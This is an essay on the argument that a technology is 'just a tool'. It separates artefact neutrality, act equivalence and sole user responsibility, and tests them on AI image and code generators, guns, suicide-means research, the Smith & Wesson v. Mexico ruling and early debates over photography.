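# When the tool that produced an act changes its moral assessment

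## What people claim when they say it is just a tool

The tool-neutrality argument is a common defence of new technologies. It holds that a technology is only a tool, so its use raises no moral question that the same use of an older tool did not raise. People have long argued this way about guns, and now do so about artificial intelligence (AI), especially programs that produce text, pictures or computer code on request. Philosophers of technology discuss part of the argument as the "neutrality thesis". The rest concerns questions in ordinary ethics about what makes one act worse than another and who is responsible for it.

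People usually argue that a technology is just a tool by comparing it to another tool. The linguist Noam Chomsky reportedly called technology "basically neutral" and compared it to a hammer, which can build a house or crush a skull (Heyndels, *Technology and Neutrality*, 2023, citing a 2014 source). In June 2019 the anonymous programmer of DeepNude, an app that turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a realistic nude, told Vice that people could do the same "very well with Photoshop" after a few hours of tutorial (*This Horrifying App Undresses a Photo of Any Woman*). In September 2025 Eline van der Velden, who created the AI-generated "actress" Tilly Norwood, called AI "a new paintbrush" (Bloomberg, *AI-Generated Actress Draws a Rebuke From Actors Union*, 2025). In January 2026 a user of the social network X wrote that blaming its chatbot Grok for indecent pictures was "like blaming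 a pen for writing something bad". Ars Technica quoted the post in *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026), where CSAM means child sexual abuse material. In July 2026 Linus Torvalds, who leads the development of the Linux operating system kernel, wrote that "AI is a tool, just like other tools we use" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

### Three claims

Remarks like these mix three claims. Artefact neutrality is the claim that made objects have no moral value in themselves and only their uses do. Act equivalence is the claim that two acts that differ only in the tool used deserve the same moral assessment. Sole user responsibility is the claim that the user, and not the toolmaker, is responsible for what the user does with a tool. "Toolmaker" covers whoever designs, trains, sells or operates the tool. Chomsky's hammer remark is about artefact neutrality, the Photoshop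 remark is about act equivalence, and the pen remark is mostly about sole user responsibility.

Each claim can be true while another is false. Suppose artefact neutrality is true and a kitchen knife has no moral value. A shopkeeper who sells one to a customer who has just threatened to stab his wife still shares the blame for the stabbing. The shopkeeper is to blame for selling the knife, even though the knife itself isn't bad. So sole user responsibility can be false even if artefact neutrality is true.

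Some city benches are divided by high bars that keep homeless people from sleeping there. In *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, Miller proposes that an object embodies a value if some of its physical features are necessary for a value-laden function and have no other reasonable justification. If nobody needs the bars as armrests, then by this standard the bench embodies a value, and artefact neutrality is false. Act equivalence could still be true, because a city that uses bars to keep people from sleeping on its benches may deserve the same criticism as one that uses a guard.

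Sole user responsibility can hold even where act equivalence fails. A burglar who opens a door with dynamite does something worse than one who uses a crowbar, because dynamite endangers the neighbours, yet the burglar may be the only person responsible in either case. A defender of act equivalence will object that the burglaries differ in the danger to the neighbours as well as in the tool. That is fair, but the claim can then be read in two ways. On the narrow reading, everything except the tool is the same, including the number of victims, the likely results and what the agent wants. Hardly anyone would deny act equivalence in this sense, but it has little use because new tools seldom change nothing else. On the wide reading, the acts only have to fit the same description, such as "making a nude picture of her". A defender of a new technology needs the wide reading, which is open to dispute.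 Much of the appeal of "you could do that with Photoshop" comes from accepting the claim on its narrow reading and then drawing the conclusion of the wide one.

Artefact neutrality matters less in these disputes than its place in the philosophical literature would suggest. Heyndels points out that the philosophers' thesis, whose main defender is Joseph Pitt, is a claim about necessity, that artefacts *cannot* embody moral values. The bench alone is enough to refute that claim, but it doesn't show that the hammer is any less neutral. Heyndels also notes that developers can use the thesis to evade responsibility for bad consequences. The shopkeeper example shows that this evasion would fail even if the thesis were true, and Miller argues that technologists keep their moral responsibilities if it is false.

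Some people reject the comparison by denying that AI is a tool at all. The programmer Rich Hickey argued in October 2026 that language models, the programs behind chatbots, are automation and not tools, because nobody can wield them. Huahai (2026), in *AI Is a Tool. Using It Well Takes Skill*, replied the next day that compilers and spreadsheets also do a great deal of work unattended, and people still wield them by choosing the inputs, examining the results and deciding what to do next. Huahai added that predictability makes a tool good, but an unpredictable tool is still a tool. Huahai seems right that the word applies, but calling a thing a tool doesn't establish act equivalence or sole user responsibility, as dynamite and the shopkeeper's knife show. The behaviour Huahai describes does matter morally, but only some users question the output, test it and reject it when it is wrong.

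### What there is to judge

People who disagree about whether the tool matters are often judging different things. There are at least five:

- the kind of act, such as insulting someone or forging a document
- the particular act, with its circumstances and results
- the blame or credit that the user deserves
- the toolmaker's conduct
- the law or norm that a society, or some smaller group, should adopt

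A particular act can be right even when that kind of act is wrong, because most wrongs are what philosophers call pro tanto wrongs, meaning there is a moral reason against them that stronger reasons may outweigh. Lying is a pro tanto wrong, but a lie that saves a life may be right. Whether someone deserves blame is a separate question from whether the act, or its kind, is wrong. A nurse who injects the wrong drug from a mislabelled bottle has done something terrible but may deserve no blame for it.

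The two sides in the dispute over Tilly Norwood talk past each other in this way. Van der Velden's paintbrush comparison is about a kind of act, making a character. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA answered that the character came from a program trained on the work of countless performers without permission or pay, and that it put actors' livelihoods at risk, as Smith (2025) reported in *Hollywood erupts as talent agents circle 'AI actor' Tilly Norwood*. The union's complaint concerns the toolmaker's conduct and what the industry should allow. Someone could accept that inventing a character with software is as innocent as painting one and still think the union has a case. Van der Velden also asked people to judge AI characters as their own genre rather than against human actors. This is hard to reconcile with the paintbrush comparison, because if the tool makes no difference, it's hard to see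 why its products need a separate standard.

Torvalds's remark has a similar history. In January 2026, kernel developers were discussing draft guidelines for code that contributors produce with tools. Torvalds (2026) told their mailing list that he wanted the text to be a "just a tool" statement. He argued that people who send in worthless machine-written code will not label it, so guidelines only reach contributors who act in good faith. Stoakes (2026) disagreed. He expected an influx of AI patches once the press reported that the kernel accepted them, and he wanted a written policy to point to when rejecting them. Bottomley (2026) answered that a chainsaw is still classed as a tool even though people can use it to deforest the Amazon. He advised starting by treating AI like any other tool and dropping it if it caused far more trouble than it solved.

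Stoakes's worry about an influx does not depend on a machine-written patch being worse than the same patch typed by hand. He could accept act equivalence for each patch and still want a special rule, because reviewers' time is limited and the number of patches is part of the problem. The kernel's guidance, *AI Coding Assistants*, forbids AI agents from adding the tag that certifies a contribution's legal origin and makes the human submitter responsible for reviewing all AI-generated code. As a norm, this is close to sole user responsibility. A project can have good reason to adopt such a norm, since somebody has to check the code, without holding that a model's developer could never share the moral blame for a bad patch.

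### Four features

If a new tool changes a moral assessment, something about the tool should explain why. Four candidates come up often, and DeepNude's programmer touched on all of them within a few days.

Scale is how many acts a tool makes possible for a given cost, time or number of people. DeepNude took about 30 seconds per picture on an ordinary computer. Vice estimated that a skilled editor would need several minutes in Photoshop, so for that editor the saving was modest. The larger change was in who could do it, since the app replaced hours of learning with a click and charged $50 for the version without a large watermark. The programmer withdrew it within days of launch. He explained that if 500,000 people used it, the probability of misuse would be too high despite the watermarks, according to Sophos (2019), though Cole (2019), in *Creator of DeepNude, App That Undresses Photos of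 Women, Takes It Offline*, reported that he also cited an overloaded server. (His explanation presumes, rather oddly, that undressing women without their consent was not already the misuse.)

Fidelity is how closely a product resembles the real thing, such as a photograph of an actual event. Vice's testers found the results passably realistic when they used a sharp picture of a woman in a bikini facing the camera, and much worse with unusual angles. Fidelity is different from deception. The paid version stamped "FAKE" in a corner of the picture, where it was very easy to crop out. The stamp could change what a viewer believed, but it left the body just as lifelike.

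Intent is what the user or the toolmaker aims to do. DeepNude's programmer said he built the app out of curiosity and fun, and sold it because he needed money. He said of his customers that if someone has bad intentions, "having DeepNude doesn't change much". His intent is separate from theirs, so judging one to be good does not show that the other is.

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with the tool and what would have happened without it. The programmer appealed to this when he said, "If I don't do it, someone else will do it in a year". Taken at face value, that means the app added a year's worth of pictures. The impact also depends heavily on which users one has in mind. A man determined to make such a picture would have sat through the tutorial, so the app changed little for him, but an idle man would never have bothered without it. The programmer could say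 that the app hardly mattered and then, days later, that 500,000 users were too many, without quite contradicting himself, because he was thinking first of a determined individual and then of a crowd.

### Contrast pairs

One can test whether one of these features matters by comparing two cases that differ only in that feature. In the first, a machine makes a realistic nude of a woman without her consent and shows it to her colleagues at its user's command. In the second, the user makes a crude cartoon of her and shows it to the same colleagues with the same aim. If the realistic picture seems worse, realism matters. The next step is to compare the machine's picture with an equally realistic one that a retoucher makes by hand. If the two seem equally bad, the machine matters only because it supplies the realism. If the machine's picture still seems worse, there is another difference to look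 for.

Even if a tool matters morally only because it supplies some feature of an act, a rule about the tool may be the only practical way to control that feature once the tool puts it within everybody's reach. Comparing the act with one done using an older tool also has limits. For some features no older tool comes close, so we have to imagine something like half a million retouchers working through the night. People's moral reactions to such imagined cases are less trustworthy than their reactions to cases they have encountered.

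James Rachels made contrast pairs famous in 1975, in an argument about euthanasia. Many doctors thought that letting a patient die could be permissible but killing one never was. Rachels imagined a man who drowns his young cousin in the bath for an inheritance, and another who plans to do the same but finds the boy already drowning and watches him die. The motive and the outcome are the same, and neither man seems better. Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die has no moral importance in itself, so it cannot matter in a hospital either.

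Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objected to this last step. A factor that makes no difference in one pair may make one in another, because its effect can depend on what else is present. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, illustrates the point with a view he ascribes to Kant: happiness makes things better if the person is virtuous and worse if the person is vicious. To put invented numbers on it, let a virtuous person's life be worth 10 if happy and 4 if unhappy, and a vicious person's −5 if happy and −2 if unhappy. Happiness adds 6 in one pair and takes away 3 in the other. A contrast argument in Rachels's style would require the two differences to be equal:

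v(virtuous and happy) − v(virtuous and unhappy) = v(vicious and happy) − v(vicious and unhappy)

Here v stands for value. The equation follows if the value of two facts together is always the sum of their values. Brown shows that this assumption fails. Combining a fact with itself gives the same fact, so its value would have to equal twice its value, which is possible only if everything is worth zero. He repairs the rule so that it counts the overlap between facts once, and the repaired rule is compatible with Kant's view. So one can accept Kagan's objection without giving up the idea that values add. Brown suggests that "Naive Additive Fallacy" would be a better name for the fallacy.

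The choice of tool can matter for one act and not for another. Typing an insult instead of handwriting it seems to make no moral difference, but typing a letter of condolence can make some, because the trouble taken is part of what the letter conveys. One pair of cases like the two letters is therefore enough to refute the claim that the tool never matters, while no number of pairs like the two insults can establish it. Finding out whether the tool matters in a disputed case requires comparing versions of that case that differ only in the tool.

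Kagan's objection does not undermine Rachels's warning that people easily confuse whether killing is worse in itself with whether most actual killings are worse than most actual cases of letting die. Similarly, most pictures from an undressing app may be worse than most Photoshop edits simply because of what people want the app for. That is a poor reason to condemn a particular picture more harshly, but it may be a good reason to criticise whoever sells the app.

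### One insulting letter

A tenant writes his landlady a letter by hand, calling her a greedy fool. The letter is an insult, and insults are pro tanto wrong, but whether this one was justified depends on the landlady. The tenant is responsible for it. Nobody would complain to the maker of the pen, and few people would want a law against it.

If he types it instead, none of the five assessments changes. If he types it to hide his identity, at least one would change, but the reason would be his anonymity, which he could have achieved just as well by writing in block capitals with a pencil.

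Next he has the letter printed and mails it to 10,000 people in the town. The particular act is now much worse, because a private insult has become a public humiliation, and he is more to blame because he chose the audience. The kind of act has arguably changed too. Hiring clerks to copy the letter by hand would seem no better, so the scale matters here and the printing press only provides it. The press does matter when we assess the law. At ten minutes a copy, the clerks would need nearly 1,700 hours, most of a working year for one person. A town can do without a rule on mass mailings when copying takes that much work, but may need one once printing makes them easy. If the printer read the letter before printing it, the printer's conduct also comes into question.

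If the tenant writes only a single copy but forges it in the handwriting of the landlady's sister, the act changes from insult to deception, and the sister becomes a second victim. His blame is greater even though only one person reads the letter. A skilled forger with a quill would have done the same wrong, so again the fidelity of the imitation matters rather than the instrument. But fidelity makes this difference only in combination with other facts. If the tenant handed an equally perfect imitation to both sisters as a joke, it would deceive nobody. This illustrates Kagan's point on a small scale, since the same resemblance makes a great difference in one pair of cases and almost none in another. The seller of pens is still not to blame, but someone who sold a device for copying other people's signatures, and advertised it for that, would be.

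In the last version, the tenant tells a machine only to write to his landlady and "get a reaction". The machine writes a letter identical to the original and sends it, and the landlady is just as hurt. The assessment of the tenant changes most. He wanted some response but did not choose this one, so he seems more reckless than malicious, and how serious that is depends on what he could have expected the machine to write. If he had read the draft before sending it, he would have adopted the insult as his own and been about as much to blame as when he wrote it with a pen. The kernel's rule that submitters review their code has a similar effect.

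The machine's counterfactual impact matters more for judging its developer than for judging the tenant. If the tenant would have written the letter himself, the machine added little to the harm, which counts in the developer's favour but hardly excuses the tenant. If he would never have written it himself, there is more reason to ask why the developer built the machine to turn a vague request into abuse, and whether there should be a rule against letting it send letters that nobody has read.

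The old-tool test is also hard to apply here, because pens and typewriters can't take instructions. The closest older counterpart is a secretary, who can refuse an instruction and shares the blame if she follows it. On the usual view, a machine can't be blamed, so the landlady has to complain to the tenant, the company that made the machine, or both.

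## Guns: the argument in its original form

"Guns don't kill people, people kill people" is the best-known version of the tool-neutrality argument. Simon Fraser University's *On Guns and other Devices* describes how the National Rifle Association, the American gun owners' lobby, uses it to oppose gun control. Taken literally, the slogan is true but doesn't count against a law, because nobody who favours gun control thinks that guns go off by themselves. People who use it may mean that a gun has no moral value in itself (artefact neutrality), or that the shooter alone is responsible (sole user responsibility). They may also mean that someone who wants to kill but has no gun will find another weapon. The argument depends heavily on this last claim, which is factual. If it is false, a law against guns could save lives even if guns are morally neutral and every murderer is wholly to blame.

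### Pitt's challenge

In 2014 the philosopher Joseph Pitt defended artefact neutrality in a chapter that takes its title from the slogan. Miller reconstructs the argument like this:

1. An artefact embodies a value in a non-trivial sense only if someone can identify that value empirically from the artefact.
2. Nobody can identify values empirically from artefacts.
3. So artefacts either embody no values or embody them only in a trivial sense.

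Pitt's main example is a set of low bridges over the parkways of Long Island. According to a famous story, which some historians dispute, the planner Robert Moses built them low to keep out buses, and so the black New Yorkers who would have taken them to the beach. Pitt asks where on the blueprint he should look for the racism. The blueprint gives the bridge's height, but it also gives the depth of the roadbed, and he sees no principled way to call one number a value and the other just a number. On the bridge itself he finds bricks and stones, and he asks what colour the values are and how much they weigh. Different people also see different values in the same object. A university's football stadium may mean prestige to its president and a step towards a professional career to its players.

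The "trivial sense" in the conclusion allows for designers' values. An engineer choosing between a cheaper and a safer way to cast a concrete ceiling has to weigh money against safety. Pitt replies that all human decisions involve values in this way, so the point is not specific to ceilings.

Miller rejects both premises. He argues that a value can be present even if no one can detect it. A blind woman who loves archery may be unable to recognise a good archer, but the archer is still good. Values in objects often work because people overlook them. A low bridge, for example, can keep buses away without a law that anyone could protest against. Miller also thinks people do identify values in objects. Designers sometimes write them down, as the makers of a computer game for teaching girls to program did with gender equity. Pitt could object that reading a document or wondering about a designer's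 reasons is not observing a bridge, but Miller answers that scientific observation also takes theory and reasoning. He responds to the charge of triviality by arguing that objects last. If the story about Moses is true, his bridges kept stopping buses long after public opinion had turned against segregation.

Heyndels agrees with Miller's conclusion but not with his reasons. The blind woman might recognise a good archer by how steadily he draws the bow, or by how he talks about archery. Even if she couldn't, Pitt needs only that some suitably qualified person could identify the value. A programmer can tell from a social network's code whether it promotes its owner's posts, even though someone who can't program can't. Values that most people overlook are still identifiable, so they don't refute Pitt's first premise either. Miller would need an example of a value that is present but that nobody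 could ever detect, and he offers none.

Heyndels therefore attacks the second premise. Pitt looks for values among the bricks because he treats an artefact as a mere physical object, fully described by its mass, shape and position. But a hammer can be good or bad, and it can malfunction, which makes no sense for a mere lump of wood and steel. To describe something as a hammer, one has to mention what it is for, and people can investigate that empirically. Historians use evidence to argue about why Moses built low bridges, and sociologists find functions that nobody intended, such as a totem pole strengthening a group's identity. If one can discover an object's purpose, and that purpose is good or evil, one can discover a value.

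This is the better answer to Pitt because it provides the evidence he demands. Pitt could still say that the evidence is about Moses, not the bridge. Heyndels nearly grants this when he writes that the values in artefacts derive from what people intend or culpably overlook, and that responsibility lies with people. So the two disagree more about how to describe a bridge than about blame.

### A kitchen knife, a gas chamber and a hunting rifle

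Miller's principle, which counted against the divided city benches, tests whether anything besides a value-laden function justifies an object's features. Heyndels looks instead at what the designer intended and what most users do with the object. The object embodies something evil when both are evil, and something good when both are good.

A kitchen knife has to be sharp to slice an onion as well as to stab someone, so Miller's principle gives no reason to say that the knife embodies violence. Heyndels's test has the same result, because cutlers make kitchen knives for preparing food and nearly everybody uses them for that.

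The Nazi gas chambers are the opposite extreme. Miller relies on a study by Eric Katz, who found that they were designed for efficient killing and secrecy. The furnaces in the camps had extra chambers for speed, and they mixed the ashes of different people because no families would come to bury them. No innocent purpose explains these features. The designers' purpose also matched the actual use, so on either account the gas chambers embodied evil. A defender of Pitt's thesis has to say they were as neutral as the knife, which is very hard to believe.

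Miller draws a further conclusion that seems less secure. He imagines people who are under attack by flesh-eating zombies and consider building gas chambers to kill them. If gas chambers are neutral, he says, building them may be permissible, but if they are inherently evil, nobody should build them even then. By Heyndels's test, however, a chamber built to save people's lives would have a different purpose from the Nazis' chambers and might embody a different value. Miller points out that the Nazis also described their victims as less than human. That is an excellent reason to distrust anyone who proposes building a gas chamber, but it doesn't show that the chamber itself would be evil.

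A hunting rifle is harder to classify. Its barrel, cartridge and sights suit it to killing a deer from a distance. If killing deer is value-laden, as both hunters and vegetarians would probably agree, the rifle arguably embodies a value about deer. But Miller's principle doesn't support holding the rifle's design responsible for a murder, because hunting justifies every feature that the murderer used. A pocket pistol is small enough to hide, which suits it to use against people rather than deer. But it could be used to attack someone or to fend off a mugger, so it might embody either aggression or self-defence.

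The two accounts also disagree about what happens when an artefact's use changes. Suppose a civil war breaks out and soldiers end up with most of a country's hunting rifles. Heyndels allows an artefact's value to change with its use, so the rifles could come to embody a new value without any physical change. Miller's principle implies that they would not, because hunting would still justify their features.

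Whether to control guns is a separate question. Morphine has innocent uses and wasn't designed for an evil purpose, yet pharmacists keep it locked up because of what people can do with it. A society could restrict hunting rifles for the same reason and still agree with Pitt that they are neutral.

### What a gun does to the person holding it

The philosopher Fabio Tollon contrasts the slogan with the view that an ordinary citizen can become a threat by using a gun, whatever his character. Peter-Paul Verbeek holds such a view. In a passage that Miller quotes, Verbeek writes that a gun "helps to define situations and agents by offering specific possibilities for action". Someone who picks up a gun in a quarrel becomes a potential gunman, and his opponent a potential victim. When the gunman shoots, Verbeek locates the agency in the man and the gun together, but doesn't deny that people are responsible.

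Miller objects that guns affect people differently. He carried an M-16 rifle for about three years of non-combat military service, and it felt like "a heavy broomstick". Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, wrote that carrying it was "like becoming a superhero", and that he knew he would pull the trigger sooner or later if he kept carrying the gun. Miller asks which of these experiences we should trust, and how people who have never carried a gun could judge.

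This is a good objection to a claim about how guns feel, but Miller could still have shot someone with his broomstick. If "potential gunman" means only that the holder is now able to shoot, then Verbeek is right about Miller as well as Canada. But the claim is then not very interesting, because every driver is a potential killer in that sense. A stronger and more useful claim would be that having a gun makes people more likely to shoot. An ethics article from Santa Clara University defends something like this. It accepts the slogan but argues that owning a gun can habituate a person, inclining him to act in certain ways without compelling him to.

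Morrow (2013), in *When Technologies Makes Good People Do Bad Things*, explains how a tool can change behaviour without changing anyone's character. An invention reduces the time, money, effort or emotional strain involved in doing something. His example is Iris, who loves musicals and lives three hours from New York. She goes to her local theatre until a fast train cuts the journey to one hour, then starts going to Broadway. To add some numbers, suppose a Broadway show is worth 10 to her, a local one is worth 5, and each hour of travel subtracts 1. Before the train, the round trip reduced Broadway's value to 10 − 6 = 4, less than the local show's 5. Now Broadway is worth 10 − 2 = 8. Her tastes are the same and nobody has forced her to do anything, but she behaves differently because of the train.

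Morrow uses this model against his own version of the neutrality thesis. On that version, an invention can have bad consequences overall only if its users act in ignorance or have "vicious" preferences, meaning preferences we could condemn someone merely for having. Even the gas chambers might count as neutral by this standard, because without vicious preferences nobody would have built them. So Morrow looks for harm that decent people do knowingly. Industrial fishing equipment makes it profitable for each crew to take more than its share. If most crews do so, the fish run out, and a crew that holds back alone only loses money. His other examples include nuclear weapons, which each country may want because others have them. Similarly, if the teenagers on a street carry pistols because the others do, each may want only to be safe, but the street becomes more dangerous for all of them.

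Morrow thinks morality doesn't require constant sacrifice, especially when one crew's sacrifice would achieve nothing, so fishing crews that put their own income before the common good aren't necessarily vicious. He adds that a failing nearly everybody has is part of the conditions in which a technology has to operate. Blaming only the failing would be like saying that the trouble with a toxic insecticide is human susceptibility to it. But John Danaher, in an essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) in 2017, argues that a fisherman who understands the problem and overfishes anyway deserves some blame. He also points out that tools can make good behaviour easier, for example by helping people monitor whether others keep to an agreement. Danaher seems right on both points, but even if a crew deserves blame for overfishing, the equipment can still explain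 why the fish ran out this year and not a century ago.

Most killers aren't minimally decent people, so the fishing example covers only part of the debate about guns. Morrow suggests an extension that fits better. Many people have some bad desires and also some reluctance to act on them, which he would represent as a penalty that applies only when they act unethically. In symbols, someone does the wrong thing if

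b − c − p > a

where b is what he would get out of it, c is what it would cost him, p is the penalty from his conscience and a is the value to him of the best decent alternative. Take an angry man for whom b is 10, p is 5 and a is 0. If killing his rival with a knife has a cost of 7 in effort, danger and nerve, the left side is −2 and he goes home. If a gun brings the cost down to 3, the left side is 2 and he shoots. (The numbers are invented.) He is to blame for the killing, and it would not have happened without the gun. The slogan invites us to choose between these two statements, but both are true.

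### Whether people find another means

How many people are in the angry man's position is an empirical question. Some of the best evidence about what people do when a lethal means disappears comes from studies of suicide. In the 1960s British homes changed from coal gas, which contained deadly amounts of carbon monoxide, to gas without it. If people who want to die find another means, the number of suicides should have stayed about the same.

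In England and Wales, the overall suicide rate fell by a third during the 1960s. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, a 2021 systematic review, reports that it fell from 24.15 per 100,000 in 1962–63 to 16.15 in 1970–71, while the rate of suicide by domestic gas fell from 10.4 to 1.75. By subtraction, the rate for other methods rose from 13.75 to 14.4, which offset only about 8% of the fall in gas suicides. Another study in the review reports a 28% increase in other methods, which would offset a little under half of the fall if applied to the same starting rate.

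The figures for Scotland fit the slogan much better. Gas suicides there fell from 4.21 per 100,000 in 1962 to 0.21 in 1975, but the total fell only from 9.10 to 8.16. By the same subtraction, a rise in suicides by other methods offset about three quarters of the fall in gas suicides. A 2010 article, *An Urgent Need to Restrict Access to Pesticides Based on Human Lethality*, states that other methods did not increase in the United Kingdom to compensate, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. International results are also mixed. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, an overview of systematic reviews from December 2025, reports results for 13 countries that removed the poison from domestic gas. Suicides by other methods rose in eight of them, fell in two and did not change in three.

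These are comparisons of the same country before and after a change, so anything else that happened in those years could have affected the totals. Unemployment rose somewhat in England and Wales, and researchers found the effect hard to determine. In Northern Ireland the total fell until 1973 and then rose well above its starting level by 1988, during a period of civil disorder. National totals also cannot show what any individual did. Some of the additional deaths in Scotland may have been among people who would never have used gas.

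The 2010 article also describes Western Samoa, where the weedkiller paraquat arrived and the authorities later banned it. The number of suicides rose and fell with the availability of paraquat, but the number of suicide attempts did not. This suggests that the slogan's defenders can be right that people turn to other means but wrong about the result, because many more people survive those means.

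*Handgun Ownership and Suicide in California* (2020), by David Studdert and colleagues, provides more direct evidence about guns. From 2004 to 2016, they followed 26.3 million adults with no earlier record of acquiring a handgun, using state records of handgun transfers and deaths. About 676,000 acquired one. Men who did so died by suicide at 3.3 times the rate of men who did not, and women who did so at 7.2 times the rate of women who did not. The difference came from suicides with firearms, as owners did not have higher rates of suicide by other methods.

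People who were already suicidal may have bought handguns to kill themselves, and the records did not show who was depressed. The risk was highest just after the purchase, but 52% of the owners' firearm suicides came more than a year later, which fits poorly with the idea that nearly all of these owners bought the gun with suicide in mind. Owners could have been more suicidal than other people without dying more often by other methods, because a suicidal person with a gun at home may use the gun instead. The study makes it likely that a handgun at home raises the risk, but not that it multiplies the risk by the full 3.3 or 7.2.

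One can't use the British suicide figures to estimate how many murders a handgun ban would prevent, because murder differs from suicide. A murderer has to deal with a victim who may run away or fight back, and some murderers plan for months and would find a weapon anywhere. But the figures do refute the general claim that removing a means makes no difference because people will find another. They also show why a slogan about blame is a poor guide to policy, since blaming the dead would not settle whether to take the carbon monoxide out of the gas.

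### When a gun maker takes part in the crime

If the supply of guns affects how many people die, the next question is whether their suppliers share responsibility. An important recent case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). Mexico has one gun shop and issues fewer than 50 gun permits a year, but its government says that up to 90% of the guns it recovers at crime scenes came from the United States. In 2021, Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers.

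The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, a 2005 federal law, bars most lawsuits against gun companies over crimes that other people commit with their products. It makes an exception if a company knowingly broke a law on the sale or marketing of guns and the violation caused the harm. Aiding and abetting someone else's illegal sale can count as breaking such a law, so Mexico had to argue that the manufacturers had helped American dealers sell guns illegally to traffickers for the drug cartels.

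According to the Court, to aid and abet a crime a person must take an active step to further it and intend it to succeed. The Court quoted Judge Learned Hand's 1938 formula that the helper must participate in the crime "as in something that he wishes to bring about". Failing to prevent a crime is rarely enough unless the person has a separate duty to act. Ordinary trade that sometimes helps criminals is also unlikely to be enough, so a merchant isn't liable just because he knows some customers will misuse what he sells. Someone can aid a whole category of crimes rather than a particular one, but only if the help is "pervasive, systemic, and culpable".

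Two earlier cases show when a business is legally responsible for how others use what it provides. In *Direct Sales* (1943), the Court upheld the conviction of a mail-order pharmacy for selling morphine to a small-town doctor who distributed it illegally. An average physician needed at most 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. The pharmacy sold this one 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, which is at least 300 times as much morphine. It gave him special discounts, used high-pressure sales methods, and continued after the Bureau of Narcotics warned it that doctors were buying from it to supply drugs illegally. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the victims of a terrorist attack sued social media companies because supporters of the Islamic State had recruited and raised money on their platforms. The Court ruled that the companies had not aided and abetted the attack, because they had treated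 these users like a billion others, although they knew about the activity and could have done more to stop it.

The Court unanimously found Mexico's case closer to *Twitter*. The manufacturers sold to distributors, who sold to dealers, and Mexico did not name the dealers it accused or give good reason to think the manufacturers knew their identities. It cited a newspaper's list of the 12 dealers whose guns had turned up most often at Mexican crime scenes, but the newspaper had explained that sales volume or location might account for this. Mexico also complained that manufacturers did not forbid bulk sales or monitor their dealers, which the Court called a failure to act rather than participation.

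Mexico's complaint about design raised the same issue as Miller's principle, which is whether a feature has any justification besides its use in crime. Colt sells a pistol that bears the image of the Mexican revolutionary Emiliano Zapata, and Mexico argued that such guns were meant to attract cartel members. The Court replied that they may also appeal to millions of law-abiding Hispanic Americans, and that many ordinary buyers want military-style rifles. It is harder to think of a lawful reason to want a serial number that can be filed off. But no federal law required serial numbers that were harder to remove, and the Court did not think that failing to improve the design amounted to taking part in the crime.

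The ruling doesn't establish that only the final user can be responsible, a rule that would make *Direct Sales* impossible. The U.S. Supreme Court also called what Mexico had plausibly alleged "a lesser wrong" and accepted that responsible manufacturers might well limit their dealers. It left open how serious the wrong was, because the Court only had to decide whether the conduct was aiding and abetting. In a separate opinion, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson treated the matter largely as a question of who should make the rules. She wrote, as Howe reported for SCOTUSblog, that Mexico was faulting the industry for practices that "legislatures and voters have declined to prohibit".

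*Amicus Brief of Dean Erwin Chemerinsky and Professor Christopher Kutz* (2025) had urged the Court to let Mexico's suit continue. It argued that knowingly supplying the means can be participation, even in the normal course of business, and cited two older cases. In the first, a bookselling company sold the negative of a model's photograph to a maker of bedsheets, allegedly knowing that the buyer would alter it to make her look like a prostitute. In the second, pupils were throwing blackboard erasers around a classroom, and one boy only picked them up and handed them back to the throwers. An eraser hit a girl studying at her desk, and she lost an eye. The Oklahoma Supreme Court held that the boy had aided and abetted the throwing, although he had not handed that eraser to the pupil who hit her.

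Both examples support the principle, but in each the supplier dealt directly with the wrongdoer. The bookseller allegedly knew what this buyer would do with this picture, and the boy could see the erasers being thrown. The gun manufacturers, as far as Mexico could plausibly show, knew only that some dealers were breaking the law.

The manufacturers' knowledge was no less certain for that reason. A company that sells a million kitchen knives can be surer that one of them will kill somebody than a shopkeeper can be about a single customer who has just threatened his wife. But the shopkeeper can easily prevent the crime by refusing that customer, and can go on serving everyone else. The knife company could prevent the killing only by selling no knives. A gun manufacturer is somewhere in between. If it could cheaply find out which dealers supply the cartels and stop their deliveries, its moral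 position would be closer to the shopkeeper's, even if a court still classed its failure to do so as mere inaction.

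## The camera, the prompt and credit for a picture

People who make pictures with new machines use the tool-neutrality argument to claim credit for themselves, whereas defenders of guns use it to keep blame away from the tool. The picture-makers argue that if a machine is only a tool, its user deserves the same praise as someone who makes a similar picture with an older tool. This is act equivalence applied to praise, and people were already arguing about it when the camera was new.

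In his review of the Paris Salon of 1859, the poet Charles Baudelaire called photography the refuge of "every painter too ill-endowed or too lazy to complete his studies", in the translation quoted in the Metropolitan Museum of Art's *Charles Baudelaire*. He wanted photography to serve the arts and sciences as printing and shorthand serve literature. He accepted it for filling travellers' albums but wanted it kept out of the realm of the imagination. He posed for photographers several times, which was consistent with this view, since he had no objection to using a camera to keep records.

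In 1859, Baudelaire complained that most photographers were lazy or untalented. That complaint applied only to the people using cameras at the time, since a gifted painter could also have taken up photography. His more serious complaint was that a camera merely copies whatever is in front of it, so the photographer's imagination plays no part in the picture. If that were true, even the best photographer would deserve no credit as an artist.

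The second complaint reached the American courts in a dispute over a portrait of Oscar Wilde. Napoleon Sarony photographed Wilde in New York in 1882, and a lithographic company printed some 85,000 copies of the picture without permission. The company argued that the Constitution lets Congress protect only the writings of authors, and that a photograph is a mechanical reproduction with no author. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Sarony in *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Company v. Sarony* (1884). The justices defined an author as the person "to whom anything owes its origin", and took "writings" to cover any form that gives visible expression to the ideas in an author's mind. They found that the picture owed its origin to Sarony because he had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and draperies, arranged the light and shade, and evoked the expression on Wilde's face.

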